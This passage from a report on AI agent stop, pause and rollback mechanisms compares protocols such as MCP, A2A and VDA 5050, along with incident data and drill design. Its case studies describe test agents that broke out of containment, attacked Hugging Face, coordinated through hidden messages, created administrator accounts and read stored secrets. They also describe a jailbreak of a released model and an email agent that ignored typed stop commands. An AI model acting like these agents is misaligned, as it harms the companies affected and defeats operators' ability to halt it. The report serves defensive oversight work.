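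Narrow stops work only if the operator knows what to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues note that stopping an agent that has escaped its contained environment without the deployer's knowledge may require several broader switches and more coordination. A narrow stop also has to exist before it is needed, and Anthropic lacked one when it withdrew two models from everyone in June 2026. Companies can prepare by giving each agent its own identity, as the NCSC recommends. They can also divide their agents into small groups and manage them with their cloud platform's existing controls, advice that IT Brew attributes to Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company.

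Too much fear of false stops also does harm. Washington's transit authority long avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it worried about pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when an escalator caught their clothing. After the death at Davis station earlier in 2026, Boston's authority ran a campaign telling people to use the buttons. Perez reports that when the same escalator trapped a second rider that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove the campaign worked, but the purchasing company should still show all its staff where the agents' pause button is and promise not to punish anyone who presses it in good faith.

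## Which standards carry override signals between vendors?

No candidate standard yet carries an emergency stop, a graceful pause and a forced rollback between the vendors of an AI agent. When a warehouse worker presses the pause button, the command has to reach vendor A, vendor C and bank D, so somebody has to build and maintain a separate connection to each. MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects them to other agents, are both in use, but they offer only a request to cancel one piece of work, and the receiver doesn't have to comply.

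Six questions help to compare the candidates:

- Does it distinguish between a stop, a pause and a rollback?
- Can an operator send the command from outside the agent's own framework?
- Does the receiver check who sent it?
- Does the sender learn whether the command took effect?
- Does the command reach agents further down the delegation chain?
- Do vendors use it?

(CHEQ and HEM, described earlier, carry a person's answers to an agent's requests, and Shared Signals carries news of a revocation, so none of them is a general override.)

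### Cancelling a request in MCP

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), vendor A's harness is the client and bank D runs the server. The protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, lets a client cancel only its own requests, and only those that appear to be in progress. A server can't cancel a client's request, and it sends the cancellation message only to announce the end of a subscription, a stream of updates that the client asked for.

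To cancel a request to a server program on the same machine, the client sends a message with the request's number and, optionally, a reason. If the connection runs over the web, as it would with bank D, the client instead closes the stream on which it was awaiting the answer, and the server must treat this as a cancellation. A broken connection therefore also cancels the request, and the bank can't tell whether the client meant to cancel, because a closed stream carries no reason.

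The server should then stop the work, free the resources and send no response. In technical specifications, "should" means a strong recommendation rather than an obligation. The server may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it.

Because the server sends no response, the harness can't tell whether bank D cancelled the payment or had already made it. If the payment went through a moment earlier, the receipt can't reach the harness, which has closed the stream. If the server is on the same machine, the receipt might still arrive, but the client should ignore it. Ignoring a late response is sensible for a web search that nobody needs any more. For a payment, the harness should log a late receipt, even if it withholds it from the model. If no receipt arrives, the harness should record the outcome as unknown and ask the bank.

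The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions, so the operator can't end all the agent's work at the bank by closing one. The harness has to cancel each request separately.

### Longer jobs in MCP

Suppose the purchasing agent sends bank D a batch of 20 invoices, which takes 200 seconds to pay. The bank can reply with a task, a numbered job that runs in the background while the harness checks on its progress. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an optional extension, defines five task states: working, waiting for input, completed, failed and cancelled. An operator can't use any of them to pause the task, and the extension has no rollback command.

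Tasks have their own cancel command, and clients must not use the ordinary one for them. Only the server decides whether a request becomes a task, so a stop button at vendor A has to support both. If the batch starts at 13:59:00 and the operator stops the agent a minute later, this can happen:

1. At 14:00:00 the harness sends the cancel command with the task's number.
2. The bank acknowledges it with an empty reply. It must do this, but it doesn't have to stop the work.
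3. The harness asks for the task's status, which is still "working".
4. At 14:02:20 the status changes to "completed".

Fourteen payments have gone out since the operator's command, and the bank hasn't broken any rules. If the batch had finished before 14:00:00, the bank could have sent the same empty reply, and only a status check would have shown that there was nothing left to cancel. The extension also allows a client to delete its records of a task as soon as it sends the cancellation, without checking the result, but a harness that handles payments shouldn't do this.

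The server's reply is deliberately empty. In an earlier version, it contained the task's current state. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks Extension*, the proposal behind the new design, explains that a separate program often decides later whether to honour a cancellation, so a state reported immediately may be of little use to the client. The new reply is more accurate because it confirms only that the request was received, but an operator needs to know that the agent has halted.

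The designers also removed a command that listed a client's tasks, because many servers can't reliably tell which tasks belong to which caller and a list might have shown one customer's work to another. As a result, if vendor A's harness crashes, an operator at another console can't use the extension to ask bank D which tasks the agent has open. To cancel them, the operator needs the task numbers. The operator also needs credentials that the bank accepts, because the server must check the caller's permission on every task request. The company should keep a copy of the task numbers outside vendor A.

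The Model Context Protocol's C# library already includes tasks. Support for tasks varies among the applications that run agents, according to a developer guide from the protocol.

The Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to programming agents. Its *Request Cancellation Stabilized* (2026) describes an optional message with which either side can ask to cancel a request. The receiver can reply with a partial result or a standard "cancelled" error.

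### Cancelling a task in A2A

The purchasing agent hands order 57 to vendor C's agent as an A2A task. A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* lists two interrupted states, in which the agent waits for input or authorisation, and four final states: completed, cancelled, rejected and failed. A task in a final state can't restart, so any further work on the order needs a new task. Cancelling is therefore a poor way to pause, because after a false alarm vendor C's agent would have to start order 57 again and might have to pay for a second lorry.

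To cancel a task, a caller needs its ID and suitable credentials. Each agent publishes a card that states how callers must authenticate, according to a guide to A2A from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation. Google Cloud's A2A service requires an access token with particular permissions, according to its reference page, *Method*. The request body must be empty, so the caller can't use it to say why or how urgently the task should stop.

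The receiving agent doesn't have to comply with a cancellation request. Google's page describes what to expect "if supported", and *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, from the data software company Redpanda, calls cancellation cooperative. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* warns that a "canceled" status acknowledges the intention to cancel but doesn't prove that an active worker has stopped. With such an implementation, the operator could see "canceled" while vendor C's agent books another lorry.

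Implementations also differ in how they respond to a request to cancel a finished task. Redpanda returns the final state unchanged. Vectara's *A2A Protocol*, which documents another company's agent platform, specifies an error instead. A copy of the A2A Protocol specification defines an error for any task that is "not in a cancelable state". This error could mean the lorry has already delivered the cartons, or the booking is still in progress and cannot be interrupted. The operator's console should therefore check the task's status after every refusal.

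A2A lets a caller list tasks, which is an advantage over MCP. It also gives related tasks a shared context ID, so a console could find vendor C's tasks for one order and cancel each of them. But each cancel command applies to only one task at one agent. Vendor C decides whether its agent then cancels its own requests to the carriers.

Developers can use the command today. Besides what the four companies above offer, the A2A project has libraries for six programming languages, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

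### What the IETF drafts ask for

Neither MCP nor A2A provides a standard outside interface with a guaranteed response, the gap that Wu described to the IETF in July 2026. Wu notes that a Microsoft toolkit includes a kill switch, but nobody has shown that it works across different frameworks.

Wu's other complaint is that current practice is mostly binary, because the agent either runs or doesn't. The problem statement calls for a range of interventions, which could apply to the purchasing agent like this:

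| Intervention | Example |
|---|---|
| Soft redirect | Buy the cartons from another supplier |
| Scope restriction | Keep ordering, but pay no new suppliers |
| Checkpoint | Save the agent's state |
| Task suspension | Halt after the current payment and wait |
| Rollback | Cancel this morning's orders and ask for refunds |
| Hard termination | Revoke the credentials and kill the harness |

*Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents* (Ma, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) requires that an operator be able to pause an agent and keep its state, or stop it outright, with or without an immediate rollback. The command must work whatever the model is doing, and it must have a separate channel so that it can reach an agent caught in an endless loop. A rollback should be able to cover one step, a whole task or all the related tasks in one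 conversation.

These requirements match the three overrides well, but they apply only to agents that manage communication networks, and the draft defines no protocol. The restriction to networks matters most for rollback, because a network operator can usually restore the earlier settings on its own routers, while the purchasing company can't take money back out of a supplier's account.

The draft also leaves part of Wu's gap open. It doesn't require confirmation that a stop took effect, sets no time limit beyond "immediately", and leaves authentication to the companies that build and deploy the systems. An early July version required agents to be able to report at regular intervals that they were still working, but Ma and colleagues dropped this later that month. They should restore it, because an operator needs some way to notice that an agent, or the link to it, has failed.

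Ma and colleagues suggest that operators could give commands in everyday language, which software would translate into a structured signal. That would be convenient for an instruction such as "stay off the northern routers tonight", but an emergency stop should be a fixed command, because translation takes time and can go wrong.

TM Forum, an association of telecoms companies, has a document called IG1507, *Intervention and Control for Agentic Operation*, which Wu's problem statement cites as a draft of version 1.0.0. IG1507 and the IETF drafts use the same key phrase and come from the same industry, so the two efforts will probably influence each other.

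*Agent Interaction & Delegation Protocol (AIDP)* (Vandoulas, 2026), a single-author draft, proposes a more general approach. An enforcement point outside the agent controls the state of every action, and an action can be "paused". Before a paused action resumes, the enforcement point must check again that nobody has revoked the agent's authority. Revoking an authority must also end every authority derived from it along the delegation chain. The enforcement point signs its status reports so the operator can trust that they came from it.

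AIDP has a state for work that took only partial effect, but none for reversed work. Its three primary messages carry requests, results and errors, not operator commands, so the rules for a paused action are clearer than how an operator would pause one.

### What has the IETF decided?

The IETF has decided very little so far. On 23 July 2026 it held a meeting in Vienna, called agentproto, to discuss whether to form a working group on communication between agents. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that a co-chair compiled with an AI agent from the note-takers' records, gives the results of several shows of hands:

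| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The votes weren't binding. Participants wanted a group but not the proposed scope, so the organisers planned a new mailing list and a revised charter. Few people were willing to implement the result, which is a concern because a standard has no effect unless someone implements it. The IETF next meets in November 2026, so any decision there is still to come.

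Overrides were only a small part of the discussion. In one example from the group's supporters, a traveller who has booked a trip through several agents wants to "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The purchasing company may similarly want to cancel the lorry for order 57 but keep the one for order 58. A sceptic replied that none of the internet's established protocols for web pages, email or remote login supports pausing and resuming, and suspected that applications should handle this. Another participant pointed out that a session is easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available.

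Only an agent's own harness can save the agent's state. But the operator still needs an agreed way to tell vendor C's harness to save it, and an application can't establish that agreement alone.

### Rules and checks that carry no command

The Agent Control Standard instead checks each action an agent attempts. Its creators, who include Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, launched it in May 2026. According to BriefGlance's *New Open Standard Aims to Tame Autonomous AI Agents for Enterprise Use* (2026), the standard defines hooks, which are points where the harness must consult a separate guardian program. These include the moments before the agent calls a tool, runs code or stores a memory. The guardian allows, denies or modifies the action.

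BriefGlance calls this a real-time kill switch, and an operator could use it as one by telling the guardian to deny everything. The purchasing agent then couldn't start another payment. But the guardian acts only when the agent reaches a hook, so it wouldn't interrupt a batch of 20 invoices that the bank had already accepted. None of the three answers saves the agent's state or reverses an earlier action. The standard could give vendors a common enforcement point if they also agree on how an operator instructs the guardian. BriefGlance's article promotes the launch and gives no evidence of use.

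ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is a technical specification that sets out principles for how people observe an AI system's state, how the system moves between states, how control passes from it to a person or another controller, and how to test all this. The protocols barely cover this handover of control. If the purchasing agent halts with 40 unpaid invoices, a colleague needs time and the right records to take over. But TS 8200 describes properties that a system should have, and two vendors could both follow it without being able to stop each other's agents.

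Some developers write the rules in a file instead. KILLSWITCH.md's *AI Agent Emergency Stop Protocol* (2026) proposes putting a text file next to an agent's code. The example on its website sets a $50 cost limit, forbids actions such as deleting a database, and lists three responses: slow down, pause and notify somebody, or stop and save the state.

The file contains sensible questions for a developer to answer in advance, but it can't enforce the answers. The agent reads it at startup, so a rule an operator adds at noon might not affect an agent that started at nine. If only the model reads the file, the limits depend on the model following them. It would be much safer for a harness to read the same limits and enforce them. The website calls the file an open standard but also offers the domain name for sale, which isn't a good sign for a format that companies are supposed to rely on.

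### How factories pause vehicles from different makers

VDA 5050, a standard for driverless factory vehicles from Germany's car maker and mechanical engineering associations, lets one controller direct vehicles from different manufacturers. The controller sends each vehicle an order, which is a route with tasks such as picking up a pallet. It can also send instant actions, which the vehicle carries out without waiting for the next point on its route.

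In version 2 of the standard, three of these actions are overrides. "Start pause" halts the vehicle's driving but keeps its order, and the vehicle then reports that it has paused. "Stop pause" lets it continue. "Cancel order" ends the whole order, and its status follows the work:

1. The controller sends the cancellation.
2. The vehicle stops where it is or at the next point on its route, depending on its design.
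3. It cancels the tasks it can interrupt and finishes the others, such as lowering a pallet. Meanwhile, it reports the cancellation as "running".
4. Once all movement and all tasks have ended, it reports the cancellation as "finished".

If the vehicle had no order, it reports that the cancellation failed and why. The controller can therefore tell apart a command in progress, a completed halt and a command with nothing to cancel. A2A could copy this by adding a "cancelling" state between "working" and "cancelled", and reserving "cancelled" for work that has ended.

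VDA 5050 addresses an easier problem, though. Each vehicle takes its orders from one controller and doesn't subcontract them, so there is no delegation chain to follow. The factory can refuse to buy vehicles that don't support the standard, while the purchasing company has no contract with most of vendor C's carriers. The standard also leaves message security to the system that transmits the messages, which is more acceptable inside one factory than between companies.

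A vehicle's own safety system handles the emergency stop, and VDA 5050 only reports it. VDA 5050 also has no rollback, so if a vehicle has moved a pallet to the wrong place, the controller has to send a new order to move it back.

### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Separate stop, pause and rollback | Command from outside | Sender checked | Confirmation | Reaches delegated agents | In use |
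|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Cancel only | For tasks, with the number and permission | For tasks, on every request | None for requests; "received" for tasks | No requirement | Yes, but support for tasks varies |
| A2A | Cancel only | Yes, with the task's number | By the method on the agent's card | A status that may come too early | Left to the receiver | Yes |
| Requirements from Ma and colleagues | Yes | Required | Left to implementers | Not required | No requirement | No, defines no protocol |
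| AIDP | Pause and cancel | An operator may pause; route unclear | Yes | Signed status reports | Yes, through revocation | A draft |
| Agent Control Standard | Allows, denies or modifies single actions | Through the guardian | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | New in 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Principles only | No message | No message | No message | No message | As guidance |
| KILLSWITCH.md | Rules for a pause and a stop | No | No | No | No | Unclear |
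| VDA 5050 | Pause and cancel | Yes | Left to the transmission system | Yes | Not needed | Yes, for vehicles |

Rollback is the rarest feature. Only the requirements from Ma and colleagues include it, and vendors can't yet implement those as a common protocol. The best confirmation of an override is in a standard for vehicles. For the next few years, a company that wants to override agents at several vendors will probably have to combine A2A or MCP cancellation with revoking the agents' credentials, and check the results itself.

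### Is a universal switch feasible?

Some security specialists doubt that any common mechanism can work. Jason Rebholz regards control of AI as a local problem. IT Brew explains that people can choose from a vast range of models and agents, and no single switch covers them all. Rebholz advises IT teams to control their own agents and keep other people's out of their systems.

There is a strong argument against a central switch. Its operator would need a list of every agent in the world, a connection to each, and the authority to stop agents that belong to other people. The operator, or anyone who stole the key, could also shut down a competitor or a hospital.

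A common message would be much more limited. It would standardize the form of a stop command, the checks on its sender and the meaning of the reply, but give nobody new authority. VDA 5050 works this way. A factory can use the same command to pause its own vehicles from five makers, but not the vehicles in the factory next door. The purchasing company could likewise stop only its own agent and the work that agent had delegated. This fits Rebholz's advice because it would help companies control their own agents.

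A shared message format would also reduce integration work. If 50 companies each connect separately to 20 vendors, they need 1,000 connections. With a shared format, each company and each vendor implements it once, for a total of 70 implementations. An engineer at the Vienna meeting complained of a similar problem with the custom connections between today's agent frameworks.

The strongest remaining doubt is whether vendors would give the message the same meaning. A2A already has a common command for cancelling a task, but one vendor's "canceled" status doesn't prove that the work has stopped, and vendors respond differently to the command when the task has already finished. A shared stop command with equally loose rules could be worse than separate ones, because the operator would trust it more. No standard helps against agents whose owners, such as criminals, ignore it. Against those agents,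 Rebholz recommends ordinary defences such as attack detection.

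## How well have overrides worked in incidents and drills?

Perez, whose four questions about stopping a system appeared earlier, also studied incidents in which an AI system was doing harm. In about 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. In most of those cases nobody sent a stop command, so the 80% figure is not the rate at which stop commands fail.

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that a non-profit maintains. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop his coding rules and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Neither model saw the other's answers. For each incident, each model recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system (if anything did) and what could have stopped it. Where the models disagreed, Perez applied rules he had fixed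 in advance, and he decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

Something stopped the system in 241 of those. The most common cause was a private decision (76 cases), as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016. Another 58 were orders from agencies or governments, 41 were court orders, and 34 were cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system, which is what most people mean by a kill switch.

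### What was missing when nothing stopped the system

In 340 of the other 972 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632, no stop was available, though one was possible. Perez attributed 506 of these to a lack of legal or institutional authority to use an existing means of stopping, and 126 to a lack of technology. He classed none of the incidents as impossible to stop.

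His example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Researchers and lawyers documented its faults for years, but neither the courts that heard the challenges nor anyone else halted it. Missing technology is illustrated by a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras couldn't distinguish from a bright sky. No system existed that would have recognised the danger in time.

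The missing element depended strongly on the kind of harm:

| Harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The first three rows depend partly on how Perez classified harm from deepfakes and other generated content. He counted it as a legal gap, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a legal remedy that works across borders. He acknowledges that software can't reliably screen such content beforehand, and a reader who gives that more weight would move many of these cases into the other column.

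For operators of agents, the degree of autonomy matters more. Perez reports what was missing at each level and the percentage of systems stopped, from which the other counts follow:

| System | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available, not used | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
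| Agent | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Somebody could have stopped the agent but didn't in 47 cases, compared with another 35 in which there was no stop to use. Perez emphasises that agents usually lacked the technology for a stop, but unused stops were more common than missing ones, so a company that only buys a better switch may be addressing the less common problem.

Most of these agents were unlike the purchasing agent, however. Two-thirds of the 120 incidents involved physical harm, and the 30 technical gaps involved 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and one other system. Six cases are too few to conclude much about software agents.

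The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was a low 0.32 for feasibility. When Perez checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed the coding of five.

Some of the categories are hard to apply. Under the rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. Perez therefore recorded no stop when a shopping mall docked its security robots within days of one hitting a child. But he recorded a stop when Uber suspended its self-driving car tests after a car killed a pedestrian. There may be a good reason for the difference, but another coder could easily have treated the two cases the same way.

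The largest limitation of the 80% figure is that it describes only harms that people reported. If an operator pauses an agent after two bad payments and recovers the money, the incident will probably never reach a public database, so the true share of AI failures that somebody stops in time could be much higher than the database suggests. Counts like these also can't show how long a command took to work. Individual cases are more useful for that.

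### Hugging Face halts an unknown intruder

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was using to test its models' hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which halted them without knowing whose they were. Each company had to carry out its own stop, and the two stops took place about a week apart (all times are UTC):

| Stage | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Between 11 and 13 July | 19 July, 12:03: an alert about its own research systems |
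| Decision | No published time | 19 July, by 17:37 |
| Command | Revoke credentials, close the way in, rebuild machines | 19 July, 17:37: start stopping the test runs |
| Effect | Last recorded action by the agents on 13 July at 14:14 | New runs blocked on 20 July; last copy of the model family shut down on 29 July |

OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), starts on 9 July because it includes an earlier stage at other companies. The timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute.

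The accounts of when Hugging Face detected the attack are harder to reconcile. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". But the Wall Street Journal reported that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The last recorded action was on Monday the 13th, so that would put the detection on Saturday. Both could be right if an automated alert came in at the weekend and nobody acted on it until Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests this happened but doesn't prove it. At their average pace, the agents would have taken about 7,800 more actions during a two-day delay.

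Hugging Face could shut the agents out without identifying them because it controlled the credentials and machines they were using, just as bank D controls the purchasing company's account. When OpenAI later found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

But the stop meant rebuilding roughly a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to *SEC536*, a course description from the security training company SANS. The stop also left the agents running. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the intruders out, agents in OpenAI's tests were still attacking OpenAI's own research systems.

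Other vendors' safety filters also slowed the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. Operators who plan to use a hosted model to investigate an agent's actions should test beforehand that it will accept the logs.

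### Five and a half hours at OpenAI

OpenAI had earlier opportunities to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to the same kind of test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity brought down an internal server, OpenAI took that server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It fixed the faults it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet the next day.

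OpenAI stopped the agents but lifted the stop too early. The agents had been exchanging messages through the server, and OpenAI acknowledges that the incident response leaders didn't realise how significant this was. With a list of checks before restarting, like the one proposed earlier for the purchasing agent, OpenAI might have caught the problem, but only if somebody had known to include a check for these messages.

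On 17 July, after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. The alert that led to the stop came two days later, and the first stop command followed 5 hours and 34 minutes after that. In the meantime, OpenAI's agents gained control of more of its research systems and read 956 stored secrets. The purchasing agent could have made about 2,000 payments in the same time. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the delay was spent investigating and how much deciding, so it isn't clear which took longer.

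Early on 20 July, after the runs had been stopped, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and six running workloads that the agents had created. That day OpenAI also connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the company. By 23 July staff reported that every workload using that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more, little-used copy. The list of things to halt had evidently been incomplete, though OpenAI doesn't say the copy did anything wrong.

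OpenAI is building tools to halt tests by type of workload, agent or task. It also plans to have software end a test if the people it alerts don't respond quickly. On 27 June somebody did respond and judged that no stop was necessary, so an automatic stop of this kind alone wouldn't have helped. OpenAI's new rule that staff must pause whenever they can't rule out real trouble is more relevant to that incident.

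### Withdrawing two models from everyone

Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 was quick but broader than the US government had ordered, because the company couldn't separate its users by nationality. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and someone then demonstrated a way around its safeguards. The government's order of 12 June covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

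| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody demonstrated the bypass; the government disclosed no specific national security finding |
| Decision | 12 June, three days after the public release |
| Command | An order that covered foreign nationals only |
| Effect | Every user lost both models, and global access returned on 1 July |

Anthropic also disputed the decision, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the stop was justified.

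The restart was more orderly. Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the demonstrated bypass, and access then returned in stages. Perez points out that existing legal provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect how to restart it. Users, including those the order didn't cover, still went without the models for 19 days.

### Typed commands and a disappearing inbox

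In early 2026, a user of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, reported that it had started deleting her email. She noticed at once and typed commands telling it to stop, but it kept deleting. By her account, she had to get to the computer it was running on and stop it there.

In this case, the user noticed the problem and decided to stop the agent within seconds, so nearly all the damage happened because her command went to the model instead of an enforcement point. Her account describes a single incident, so it can't show how often typed commands fail. But this failure is what one would expect when the only way to control an agent remotely is through its chat window. A button on her phone that cut off the agent's access to the mailbox would have been enough to stop the damage.

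### Can companies stop their agents today?

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 prominent agents compiled by academic researchers, includes several autonomous agents with no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only documented options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. The index covers what vendors disclose, so an agent in it may have an undocumented stop function, but that is of little use to an operator who has to find it during an incident.

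The most pessimistic figure from surveys of companies that use agents comes from Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026). Only 6% of respondents could revoke a misbehaving agent's access within an hour. Gravitee commissioned the survey of 900 senior technology leaders, 600 in the United States and 300 in the United Kingdom, in October 2026. It sells software for managing agents, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared.

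Other surveys give much higher figures:

- Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* reports that 26% of companies can revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes and 55% within hours.
- In a survey covered by SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, 32% could detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means.

The survey figures conflict, because if 26% of companies can revoke access within minutes, at least 26% can do it within an hour, not 6%. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since in a random sample of 900 it would usually move a figure of 6% by only about 1.5 percentage points. The surveys probably reached different kinds of company or worded the question differently. Some respondents may have imagined disabling a single account, while others imagined finding every token an agent holds at a dozen suppliers. Okta also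 has a commercial interest in the answer.

These figures are respondents' estimates of what their companies could do, not test results, and people are often wrong about tools they seldom use. Gravitee also asked about experience, which is better evidence, and 58% said they had already revoked an agent's access during a live incident. Since only 6% of respondents could revoke access within an hour, at least 52% had needed to do it in an emergency and still couldn't do it that fast.

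In Gravitee's survey, 40% of respondents connected their agents to those of other organisations, but only 27% had defined who was accountable along the chain. Revoking access may not be enough to stop an agent. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), which covers a survey by the security company Delinea, notes that some organisations can revoke an agent's credentials immediately but need longer to end its session.

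### What a stand-down drill should measure

A company can test its override by using it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it has lost access to all systems and is doing nothing. Agents that work together need to be tested together. Stopping one agent in a laboratory would have revealed little about stopping the roughly 1,200 in the Hugging Face incident, which were supposed to work separately but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

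For the purchasing agent, the company could set up a copy with a test account at bank D and imaginary orders for vendor C. The drill would go like this:

1. Somebody decides beforehand what counts as a pass, for example no payment more than 30 seconds after the command.
2. The agent works normally, with payments in progress and deliveries already handed on.
3. At a random moment, the operator sends the emergency stop.
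4. Staff collect the records of bank D and vendor C, and compare them with what vendor A's console displayed.
5. They try to use the agent's old credentials, and to start the agent without clearing the stop.
6. They wait a day, in case a scheduled payment goes out.

Random timing matters because stopping the agent between two payments is easy. If staff always press the button when the agent is idle, the drill never tests a stop during a payment.

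Suppose the operator sends the command at 14:00:00 and these results come back:

| Source | Last sign of activity | Time after the command |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A's console | "Stopped" at 14:00:08 | 8 seconds |
| Bank D's records | A payment at 14:00:17 | 17 seconds |
| Vendor C's records | A booking at 14:06:00 | 6 minutes |
| Test of the old credential | Still accepted at 14:09:00 | 9 minutes |

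Payments stopped within the 30-second limit. The console showed a stop latency of 8 seconds, but vendor C's agent was still booking lorries six minutes later, and a thief with a copy of the credential could have used it for at least nine minutes. The drill failed, but it was useful because staff now know that they need to ring vendor C and ask bank D about its tokens.

The drill should also measure what the stop breaks, such as staff's own access to the bank or logging after 14:00:08. A graceful pause needs its own drill, in which the agent resumes and staff check that it hasn't paid any invoice twice. In a forced rollback drill, staff would count the effects that remain.

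A test copy can't reproduce every part of the real system. Vendor C may not offer a test service, and a test account at the bank may use different tokens. The company should therefore sometimes pause the real agent for a minute to check that the pause works with real credentials. This delays only six payments.

People need drills too, since the longest delays in the OpenAI case came before anyone sent a command. In such a drill, a colleague makes the test copy pay an unknown supplier without telling the operator, then measures how long someone takes to notice, decide and find the right button. The company should run one on a Saturday night. These drills take time and annoy people, so there will never be many of them.

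### How many drills are enough?

Homeland Security Newswire recommends giving agents no access to systems until the organisation is sure they will obey an order to stop. No number of drills can make anyone completely sure, but drills can put an upper bound on how often agents fail to stop.

If a stop fails with probability *p* and the drills are independent, the chance of *n* drills in a row without a failure is

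(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of stops fail, the chance of 300 successful drills in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A company that sees 300 successes can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, but not that the rate is zero. If one stop in 200 fails, a company still has a 22% chance of seeing 300 perfect drills.

If none of the drills failed, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of drills. This is slightly too high for small numbers of drills, for which the table gives the exact value.

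| Drills without a failure | Failure rate is below, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After a year of monthly drills without a failure, a company can claim only that its stop fails less than 22% of the time. If one of 300 drills fails, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and getting back to 1% would take about 470 drills in total with no other failure. In practice staff would repair the fault and start counting again, but they shouldn't dismiss the failure as a fluke and leave it out.

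The same arithmetic applies to speed. If a company records how long the agent takes to stop in each of 300 drills, it can be 95% confident that at least 99% of stops are no slower than the slowest one recorded. The average is less useful, because an average of 12 seconds could include one stop that took an hour.

These limits assume that the drills resemble real emergencies. Three hundred drills run in one afternoon, on one server with a perfect network, test little more than one set of conditions. Old results may also not apply after an update. If vendor A changes its harness every two weeks and the company wants 300 drills on each version, the company needs to run about 21 a day. Software can run that many on a test copy, but the company can't run that many with a tired manager taking part.

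### Four parts that each work 99% of the time

A stop that spans several vendors is less reliable than any of its parts. Suppose the harness, the model service, vendor C's agent and the bank each stop correctly in 99% of cases, and their failures are independent. The chance that all four stop is

0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96

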